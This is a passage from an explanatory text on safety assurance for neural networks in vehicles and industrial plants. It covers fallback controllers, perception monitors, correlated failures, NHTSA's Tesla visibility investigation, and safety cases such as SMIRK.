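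The rule has to switch while the verified controller can still prevent the harm. The states from which it can do so form the recovery region. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, with a verified controller that does nothing but brake at b = 6 metres per second squared. At speed v it stops in time if the distance d is at least v²/(2b), which is 33.3 metres at 20 metres per second. Switching at exactly 33.3 metres would be too late, because the network chooses an action for a tenth of a second at a time and might choose to accelerate. The rule therefore assumes the worst action available. If the car can accelerate at a = 3 metres per second squared during a step of length Δ = 0.1 seconds, the network may keep control only while

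d ≥ vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, this comes to 36.4 metres. In exchange for three metres, the car never hits the obstacle whatever the network does, as long as the brakes work and the measured distance is right. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it still holds after retraining.

Most machines have more complicated dynamics. According to Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, the original design used a linear controller and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. If x lists how far each state variable is from its target, the function is

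V(x) = xᵀPx

where P is a matrix that the engineers choose so that V falls whenever the verified controller is in charge. A machine that starts with V below some limit c then stays below it. The states with V below c form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the engineers pick the largest one that fits inside the machine's safe limits.

Zhong and colleagues consider these regions too conservative, and part of the reason is geometric. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79 percent of it. With four state variables the share falls to 31 percent, and with six it falls to 8 percent. So even if the verified controller could recover from every state within the limits, it would take over far too often.

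Later versions enlarge the region with reachability analysis, the step-by-step computation of possible states that closed-loop proofs also use. But the fallback then only keeps the machine safe, whereas the verified controller in the original design also performed the main controller's task, though less well. A delivery robot using the newer kind of fallback might just stand still, while the older kind would still get it to its destination.

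Safe-visor, designed by Zhong and colleagues, is for machines subject to random disturbances. A supervisor checks each command from the unverified controller before it takes effect. If the command breaks the safety rules, the supervisor replaces it with one from a "safety advisor", which computes the command most likely to keep the machine safe. The rules can cover single states or sequences of events, such as the order in which a robot may enter two areas. Because the disturbances are random, the design can guarantee only a probability of staying safe. The advisor relies on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. Zhong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by computing with a simplified model of the machine and allowing for the model's error.

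A control barrier function can alter the network's command just enough to keep the machine in a safe region, without switching controllers. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) warn in *Failing with Grace* that such corrections can conflict with the original command and leave a robot stuck short of its goal. They prefer to train the network to avoid obstacles, and compute a worst-case bound on any violation that remains. This is the kind of bound an assessor wants, but they derive it only for a robot of known shape among stationary obstacles.

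All these designs depend on knowing the machine's state. If a camera network misses an obstacle, the switching rule has no distance d to compare with 36.4 metres, and the car drives on. Simplex therefore protects well against a network that chooses bad actions, but it is not enough on its own against one that perceives the world wrongly.

### Checking what a camera network reports

A perception monitor can miss a dangerous output or raise a false alarm about a good one. Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

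The monitor that needs the least computation uses the network's own confidence, for example by raising an alarm when the highest probability it gives any answer is below 0.8. Networks are often overconfident, so developers look for better estimates. They can train several networks and compare the answers (an ensemble), or run one network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Both methods treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty. An ensemble of ten networks needs 300 evaluations a second to process 30 frames a second, and if all ten have the same gap in their training images, they may agree on a wrong answer.

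Conformal prediction is a calibration method with a statistical guarantee. Developers take n labelled images that played no part in training and give each a score for how badly the network's output fits the label, such as one minus the probability of the correct class. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the threshold. In operation, the network reports every class whose score is within the threshold, and this set includes the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 999 images and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score. If the set for some patch contains both "road" and "pedestrian", the car can slow down.

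The guarantee fails under distribution shift. It also holds only on average, so if a tenth of the images show night scenes, 99 percent overall could mean 99.9 percent by day and 91 percent at night. With n labelled images, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a guarantee of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 of them. As with the rule of three, guaranteeing a very low failure rate would take too many examples.

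Other monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on familiar images tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the alarm score. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* noted in 2021 that researchers had worked mostly on images with a single label and had not yet studied such monitors extensively for object detection.

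The results for object detection since then are modest. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar objects pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. In *VOS* (2022), Du and colleagues described a monitor for a detector trained on road scenes. With the threshold set this way, it missed about 44 percent of the unfamiliar objects from one public photo collection and about 36 percent from another. The false alarms are just as much of a problem, since a street with 20 familiar objects would produce about one per frame.

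Part of the miss rate comes from faulty tests. He, Wu and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025) that about 13 percent of the objects detected in supposedly unfamiliar test images belonged to familiar classes. A monitor is right to let those objects pass, but the test counts this as a miss. If the same share applied to the 44 percent result, and every mislabelled object had counted as a miss, the corrected rate would still be about 36 percent, or (44 − 13)/87. The researchers got better results by retraining the detector itself on artificial unfamiliar objects. Together with a monitor, this cut false detections by 88 percent on their road-scene benchmark.

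Monitors of this type check only the objects that the detector reports. They can stop a car from treating a kangaroo as a cyclist, but they cannot identify a pedestrian that the detector missed.

Plausibility rules compare the network's outputs with physics and with each other. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance d appears h = fH/d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 1.7-metre person 20 metres away appears 85 pixels tall. If the network draws an 85-pixel box around a pedestrian and the tracker puts her at 60 metres, she would have to be 5.1 metres tall, so the box or the distance must be wrong. Engineers write such rules by hand and can verify them like ordinary software. A rule can also flag a tracked pedestrian who vanishes from an open road, but it can't flag one the network never detected.

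A second sensor, such as radar, can detect a pedestrian the camera missed altogether. Suppose the camera misses 1 percent of pedestrians and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the radar misses 5 percent and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, and their errors are independent.

| The car brakes when | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the camera reports a pedestrian | 1% | 0.1% |
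| either sensor reports one | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| both sensors report one | 6% | 0.0002% |

Adding a radar can therefore make a car more or less likely to miss someone, depending on the rule that combines the sensors.

### Failures that the network and monitor share

Suppose a network gives 10^−4 dangerous outputs per hour and its monitor misses 1 in 100 of them. If the monitor's misses are independent of the cause of the network's failure, the rate of dangerous outputs that get through is

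10^−4 × 10^−2 = 10^−6 per hour

Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous outputs have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun shining into the only camera. The monitor catches none of that tenth and 99 percent of the rest, which leaves

0.1 × 10^−4 + 0.9 × 10^−4 × 10^−2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−5 per hour

That is eleven times as much. Catching more of the failures that don't have a shared cause would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all of them would leave 10^−5. To get down to 2 × 10^−6, the engineers would have to reduce the proportion of failures with a shared cause from a tenth to about a hundredth, probably by giving the monitor a different sensor.

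By the rule of three, showing on the road that dangerous outputs get through at a rate below 10^−6 per hour takes 3 million hours without one, whether or not the network has a monitor. Testing the network and monitor separately takes much less testing. For the network, 30,000 hours without a dangerous output supports a rate below 10^−4 per hour. For the monitor, catching all of 300 staged failures supports a miss rate below 1 in 100. But the assessor may multiply the two figures only if the staged failures have the same causes, in the same proportions, as those on the road.

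Even for ordinary software, it is a poor assumption that separately written programs will fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students or teams at two universities independently wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and most of the others failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 130 tests. They did so in 1,255, evidently because different people had found the same inputs hard. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

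Networks appear to have this problem too. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image classifiers of quite different designs tend to get the same images wrong, much more often than by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Language models are very different from pedestrian detectors, but developers in both fields train different networks on much the same data, so a second camera network is a weak check on the first.

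Geirhos and his co-authors also compared the classifiers' errors with people's and found that they overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. In this respect, a person is a better monitor than another network, because a person is less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier being monitored.

### False alarms and safe states

A monitor that checks ten decisions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it intervenes

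36,000 × 0.001 = 36

times an hour without need. If the network gives 10^−4 dangerous outputs per hour, there are 360,000 false alarms for every real one. Limiting the false alarms to one in ten hours would take a rate of 1 in 360,000 checks, far below the 5 percent at which researchers test monitors for unfamiliar objects.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the monitor intervenes. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur once in a billion times. In practice errors cluster, so the reduction in false alarms is much smaller, and waiting for repeated alarms delays the intervention. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was also meant to suppress false alarms.

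Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what the fallback does. Suppose each unnecessary intervention has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. Then 36 false alarms an hour would cause an average of 3.6 × 10^−5 injuries per hour, more than three times the rate at which dangerous outputs got past the monitor in the example with shared causes. Making the monitor more sensitive would then increase the total risk.

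NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 incidents of unnecessary braking by Tesla's driver assistance among 695,000 cars, or one for every 27 cars, and no crash or injury. The agency closed the investigation in June 2026 after more than four years, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that brief, unnecessary braking by a passenger car rarely hurts anyone, but it doesn't apply to a truck that stops completely in a travel lane. Stopping also varies between trucks because the liquid in a tanker moves around, so a tanker has to stop quite differently from a van trailer full of paper towels, as the truckers' representative Lewie Pugh pointed out in remarks reported by Land Line.

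A fallback is simplest when the machine can stop at once and stay stopped, as many industrial robots can. A car on a freeway has no immediate safe state. Braking in the lane risks a collision from behind, and pulling over requires the car to find a gap and a shoulder, perhaps using the perception system that has just failed. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but the patient still needs insulin. Some chemical reactors still need cooling after the feed stops.

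For such machines, the fallback needs enough working equipment to reach a safe state, including sensors unaffected by whatever made the network fail. Engineers can make this easier by designing the system to intervene in stages. A car that slows from 30 to 15 metres per second when visibility drops needs only a quarter of the braking distance if the camera then fails. An unnecessary slowdown is also less dangerous than an unnecessary stop, so the monitor can use a more sensitive threshold for slowing than for stopping.

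### The driver as fallback

Most cars with automated steering and braking leave the problem to the driver. A person can recognise unfamiliar things and find a place to stop, and her errors differ from a network's, but she has to be paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research that found even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

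Drivers can become less attentive as the network improves, which can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 99 percent of the failures, leaving 10^−5 uncaught failures per hour. If a later version fails a tenth as often but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 percent, the rate of uncaught failures is still 10^−5 per hour. An assessor therefore can't assume that drivers will catch the same share of failures with a later version as they did with an early one.

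Carmakers also monitor the driver, but this monitoring can fail too. Tesla mainly uses a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, Tesla's manual says the monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, and some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. Four months later, after cars with the remedy had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it worked.

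On the night of 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the car's Full Self-Driving system on. Nobody has confirmed that the system was active. If it was, both its perception and its driver monitoring failed.

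### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. Until 2021 Tesla used both radar and cameras for driver assistance, then began to rely on cameras alone. It gave the cars a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

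NHTSA began investigating this monitor on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. By then, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and was looking at six more (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and, according to Digital Trends, was still under way after the October crash.

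In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the monitor either failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures seem to share a cause, because glare or dust that hides a vehicle from the camera also degrades the images the monitor relies on.

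A radar would probably have broken that link, because glare, fog and dust affect it very little. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended switching it off in a post quoted by Jalopnik, writing that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. A poor radar may add false alarms in clear weather and still be the only useful sensor in dust. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* notes that unexpected braking declined as Tesla moved to cameras alone and updated its software in early 2022. The timing doesn't show which change was responsible. If dropping the radar helped, Tesla reduced unexpected braking, which had caused no recorded crashes, but lost a safeguard against a kind of error that has killed someone.

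Tesla began developing an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 Tesla told investors that its cars could count photons directly from the camera sensor and that this eliminated the glare problem. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July with answers due by 12 August, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its thresholds, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. The agency also asks for the size of the monitor's training, validation and test sets. This suggests that the monitor is a trained classifier, in which case the safety claim depends on the monitor's network instead of the one it monitors.

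NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how quickly drivers react. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs three seconds to take over covers 90 metres before she brakes, and another 64 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. If dust limits her view to 100 metres, a warning that comes when an obstacle appears is too late unless the car has already slowed to about 80 km/h. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Fewer and milder alerts annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen may not notice a silent yellow one.

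Fixing such a monitor can take several attempts. In a separate investigation, this one into collisions with parked vehicles, Tesla released an update on 15 January 2025 to improve the detection of blocked cameras, according to Electrek. It released two more on 20 and 30 January because the system was still missing blockages caused by snow or condensation.

Nobody can calculate the visibility monitor's miss rate from the nine crashes alone, because they exclude the times it warned the driver soon enough. The counts NHTSA requested could make the calculation possible, but only for events Tesla can find in its records. Tesla has told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes the count may omit some crashes as a result.

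## Writing and judging the safety case

A test, a proof or a monitor addresses only part of what can go wrong with a network, so an assessor needs to see how they fit together. Developers explain this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The assessor checks whether the system could still be dangerous even if all the evidence is correct.

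### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a safety case is shaped like a tree, with one claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which also has symbols for context and assumptions.

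Suppose a pedestrian detector triggers emergency braking in a car with a driver. The engineers decide that the car may fail to brake in at most 2 of 100 encounters in which it should, and they allow the network half of those failures. With invented numbers, the network's part of the case could look like this:

| Label | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A | The detector is safe enough for emergency braking in this car, by day, at up to 50 km/h | B and C |
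| B | It misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians in the car's path | D, E and F |
| C | It causes less than one unnecessary braking in 100,000 km | A similar set of claims |
| D | The test encounters resemble those the car will have | Comparison of the test set with recordings of ordinary driving |
| E | The network in the car is the one the engineers tested | Identical checksums of the two files |
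| F | The detector missed 4 pedestrians in 1,000 independent test encounters | Test report |

The detector missed 0.4 percent of the pedestrians in the test, but B requires an upper bound on the miss rate. With four misses, the 95 percent confidence bound is 9.15 divided by the number of encounters, or 0.92 percent, which is just low enough. A fifth miss would have raised the bound to 1.05 percent, too high to support the claim.

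This result applies to driving on the road only if D and E are true. If the engineers retrain the network after the test, E becomes false. The test report is still accurate, but it no longer supports B.

The top claim, A, follows from B and C only if missing pedestrians and braking without reason are the only ways the detector can cause harm. A detector that finds every pedestrian a second too late could satisfy B and C and still be dangerous. An assessor who checks only the test reports would not notice this, because the mistake is in how the engineers divided A into B and C.

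### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, grades each function from A to D by exposure, controllability and severity. A higher grade obliges the developers to use stricter methods. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, point out that some of these methods don't work for a network. In source code review, engineers read the program to find mistakes, but a network's behaviour depends on learned numbers. There may be hundreds of millions of them, and nobody can find a mistake by reading them. Coverage testing requires tests that together run every part of the code, but a network's code mostly repeats the same few operations, so a single image runs nearly all of it, whatever the network has learned. In workshops, Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the standard is a poor fit for neural networks.

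ISO 21448 suits networks better because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. However, Burton and McDermid (2023) note in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for unknown triggering conditions.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically about AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Abrecht and colleagues say that the idea of organising the work around safety concerns helped inspire the document.

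UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US safety organisation UL, is built around the safety case. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to document design decisions, risk assessments, test procedures and safeguards, and to support every claim with evidence and reasoning. This gives an assessor a thorough record to examine, but the machine it describes may still not be safe enough.

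The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the network's role in the machine and the scope of the case.
2. Turn the machine's safety requirements into requirements for the network.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the network and test it during development.
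5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it and test the whole machine.

AMLAS has six stages, and each one after the first covers one part of the development. Every stage ends with an argument, and the developers then combine the six arguments. AMLAS supplies patterns for these arguments and lists 34 items for developers to produce. It specifies what kinds of evidence they need, but they still have to show that they have enough.

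### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, so outsiders have little to study. An exception is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that the Swedish research institute RISE built with several engineering firms. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to it and published the software, data and argument.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain is deliberately tiny, but the safety case still required all 34 items. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

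When radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a runtime monitor called a safety cage uses an autoencoder and some plausibility rules to check whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the image passes, so the cage can block braking but never start it. It is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which the team considered very hard for a driver to counteract.

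Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on about 209,000 images of people and objects that were absent from the training data. The table compares the results with the four main numerical requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
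| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with objects such as cones and cubes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the objects. It avoided 23 of the 25 collisions. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

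The SMIRK team is open about many of the gaps in its safety case. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing that the team did not deliberately put there, so the network had little chance to mistake other things for people. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. SMIRK also missed 22 percent of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. An assessor would normally want that record, to check who had tested whose work.

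### Looking for defects in SMIRK

The last row of the table does not support the team's conclusion. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail. The paper's table of results lists the limit as 3 percent, without explanation. The complete system fails on 2.3 percent of sequences, which meets the looser limit but not the original one. The network alone would meet the original limit, but it produces too many false detections. So neither version meets all four requirements as written.

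An assessor must also check that each figure applies to the system that will be used. The miss rate of 0.18 percent is for the network without its cage, and the rate for the complete system is almost eighteen times as high.

Most of those additional misses are of a male road worker, one of three people in the test images. The others are a woman in business clothes and a child. Adding the cage raises the number of images in which SMIRK misses the road worker from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 for the woman. Nearly all of the 2,600 images show him within 50 metres. There are about 29,000 images of him at that range, so SMIRK misses him in roughly 9 percent of them. The limit is 7 percent, and SMIRK meets it on average only because it does much better on the other two people.

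The likely reason is that the training images showed only people in casual and business clothes, so the autoencoder reconstructs work clothes badly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so an error in one frame can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter and produce the clustered misses that cause most of the danger. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group, but nearly all the misses of children occur at more than 80 metres, beyond the range the requirements cover.

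The whole-system tests would probably not have revealed this problem. Four of the 25 encounters involved the road worker, and the team repeated each once with small random changes. SMIRK braked in all eight runs. But even if the runs were independent, a system that failed 30 percent of the time would still have a 6 percent chance of passing them all.

The top requirement is that SMIRK starts to brake when a collision is imminent, so the two collisions counted as passes. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. The car had about a second before impact, and hard braking in that time should have reduced its speed by several metres per second. There may be a harmless explanation, but an assessor should ask for it.

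Some items in a safety case exist mainly to get it approved. Borg and colleagues say they required the images to contain both positive and negative examples partly to pre-empt assessors' questions. The requirement is harmless, but the team considered it largely redundant for this type of network. The 93 percent limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, but that doesn't show the limit is strict enough.

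Independent work partly guards against such habits. The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system using data that the team has specified and collected itself. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement would suggest that the requirements are right. For example, a second team might have set a limit for each type of pedestrian in SMIRK. Independent testers checked SMIRK's network, but the paper's first three authors, who worked for the organisations that had developed the network, decided whether the whole system had passed two of its main requirements.

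Assumptions are harder to check than results, because there may be no document that contradicts them. It helps to ask what observation would show that an assumption is false, and whether anyone has looked for it. SMIRK's developers used cones, cubes and similar shapes to represent everything unfamiliar, and the cage rejected all of them. That result looks excellent, but it doesn't show how the cage treats an unfamiliar person.

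Evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on models owned by another company, which may change them without notice. They write mainly about language models, but a carmaker that buys a camera with a built-in network could have the same problem. They propose versioned safety cases, which developers update after every round of tests. For this to work, every test report has to identify the exact network, monitor and thresholds it covers. SMIRK is a good example because its public repository records each change.

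Anyone can find these defects because the team published its tables and code. Few commercial safety cases can be checked this way, so SMIRK's visible flaws are not evidence that its safety case is worse than commercial ones.

### Turning proofs and operating data into a number

Even an assessor who finds no defects still has to judge how likely the top claim is to be true. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to calculate this. They measure safety by the probability that the network gives a wrong answer to the next input:

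G = Σ O(x)

Here O(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use, and the sum is over all inputs that the network gets wrong. The list of probabilities O(x) for all possible inputs is called the operational profile.

The framework first uses evidence from development to establish some confidence that G is small. It then uses conservative Bayesian inference to increase that confidence with evidence of failure-free operation.

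Zhao and colleagues divide G into three parts to connect it with the developers' work. If a network is wrong 1 percent of the time, for example, 0.2 percentage points might come from images so ambiguous that people disagree about them, errors no classifier could avoid. Another 0.3 points might arise because no network with this arrangement of layers can do better, and the other 0.5 because training did not find the best such network. Developers of a safety-critical network should try to reduce the last two parts to zero. But Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how much most development activities reduce them, so assessors would have to rely on expert judgement and past experience.

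Robustness proofs are the one activity for which the paper works out a number. The engineers prove local robustness around many labelled inputs. They then calculate ε, the probability that a new input falls outside all the regions these proofs cover. If every answer inside the regions is correct, then

G ≤ ε

The assessor also states a confidence θ that this reasoning holds. The reasoning assumes that the verification program has no faults, that all inputs within a region have the same correct label, and that the engineers know the operational profile. The second step also assumes that successive inputs are independent and that neither the network nor the operational profile changes.

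The proof step works well for networks with few inputs. For a network with a single input, 45 non-overlapping regions that each cover 2 percent of the input's range cover 90 percent in total, leaving an ε of 10 percent. For a camera network, ε would be practically 100 percent, because the regions are tiny compared with the ordinary differences between two photographs of the same street.

Failure-free operation can't make up for a large ε, because this method never supports a claim stricter than ε. The result also depends heavily on θ, which plays the same role as the assessor's prior confidence does in the calculation for driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues say that determining θ rigorously is an open challenge, though they argue that every safety case involves a similar judgement.

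The framework is therefore promising for small controllers but, so far, of little use for cameras. It does let the assessor see which assumptions the number depends on. The paper also sensibly suggests restricting how a machine is used while its safety case is still weak, and relaxing the restrictions as failure-free experience accumulates. This works only if a failure under those restrictions would do little harm.

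### Whether an argument can bound the risk

Those who think no argument can bound the remaining risk can point out that the lists of safety concerns may be incomplete. A safety case showing that the developers have dealt with all fourteen concerns on the Bosch list supports the top claim only if the list omits nothing important, and nobody has shown that. Burton and McDermid write that unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems of this kind. A manufacturer can argue that these conditions are rare, but that argument is uncertain, and more so for more complex systems.

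Many thresholds also lack an empirical basis. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. Researchers proposed it as a substitute for the coverage tests used on ordinary software. But if each neuron responds to one image in ten, independently of the others, then 50 images are enough to activate

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5 percent

of them. All 50 could show the same street at noon. As of 2021, neither experience nor data showed what level of coverage would be enough for any particular use.

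Developers can avoid such thresholds by reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. British safety engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule is good for deciding when to stop testing, but it sets no upper limit on the risk. A sign detector that misses 1 stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build and still be unfit for a driverless car.

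Finally, an assessor can rarely put a number on her confidence in the argument. Burton and McDermid use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the evidence, the reasoning and whether both will remain valid. Small doubts can add up. If a case depended on all 34 AMLAS items and the assessor had a 1 percent doubt about each, her total doubt could be as high as 34 percent. It could also be much lower, since one mistake might affect several items and some items matter little, but she has no reliable way to tell.

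Abrecht and colleagues reply that unknown conditions affect every automated vehicle. This is a good answer to anyone who would forbid networks but allow hand-written software to do the same job, because requiring a complete list of dangerous conditions would rule out both. But the reply does not put a limit on the risk, and it does not answer eight of the fourteen concerns, those about data and networks, because they are specific to deep learning.

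Another reply is that society accepts human operators without proof. A new driver gets her licence without anyone proving that she will recognise every pedestrian. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than people or older systems that nobody formally certified. This is a good answer to a demand for proof, because it would be unreasonable to require of a network what no driver could provide. The comparison also gives the assessor a target that someone has measured.

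But the comparison doesn't show that an argument can bound the risk. We know how often human drivers kill people because they have driven trillions of miles, and a new network has no such record. Lee and colleagues themselves say that relying on comparisons weakens the deductive basis of a safety case.

An argument can, however, extend a measured bound to conditions outside the test, and how far it can do so depends on how strict the limit is. In the pedestrian example, the test gave a bound of 0.92 percent, provided that the test encounters resemble those on the road. Suppose the assessor sees a 1 percent chance that they don't, and thinks the detector would then miss 10 percent of pedestrians. This possibility adds

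0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, to the miss rate she should expect. That matters little if the limit is 1 in 100, so the literal claim that no argument can bound the risk looks too strong for a braking system that assists a driver. If the limit were 1 in a million, the same doubt would be a thousand times too large.

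## Neural networks in the control of industrial plants

A network in a chemical plant rarely has to meet a strict bound by itself. Engineers were designing plants to survive mistakes by the control system long before anyone trained a controller, and they still do. One set of equipment runs a distillation column or reactor from minute to minute. Separate equipment shuts it down if a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. If the shutdown fails, the pressure of the gas opens a relief valve. An assessor can therefore accept a fairly loose bound on the controller, as long as the other equipment is reliable and doesn't fail for the same reasons.

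### Control and shutdown

Most everyday control uses PID controllers. Each one adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model of the process to set the controllers' targets. The protection system is much simpler. It typically has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it may not need to act for years, but when it does, it has to act within seconds.

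Two standards govern this arrangement. IEC 61508 is the general one, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Companies are fairly free in how they build the everyday control system, but unless it meets the safety requirements, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10^−5 times per hour, or about once in 11 years. It must also be separate enough that its failures can't disable the protection system.

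Each protection function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much it has to reduce the risk. Zhang and Li note that a higher level requires more time and effort for verification. The levels correspond to these failure rates:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
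| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

The middle column applies to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or all the time.

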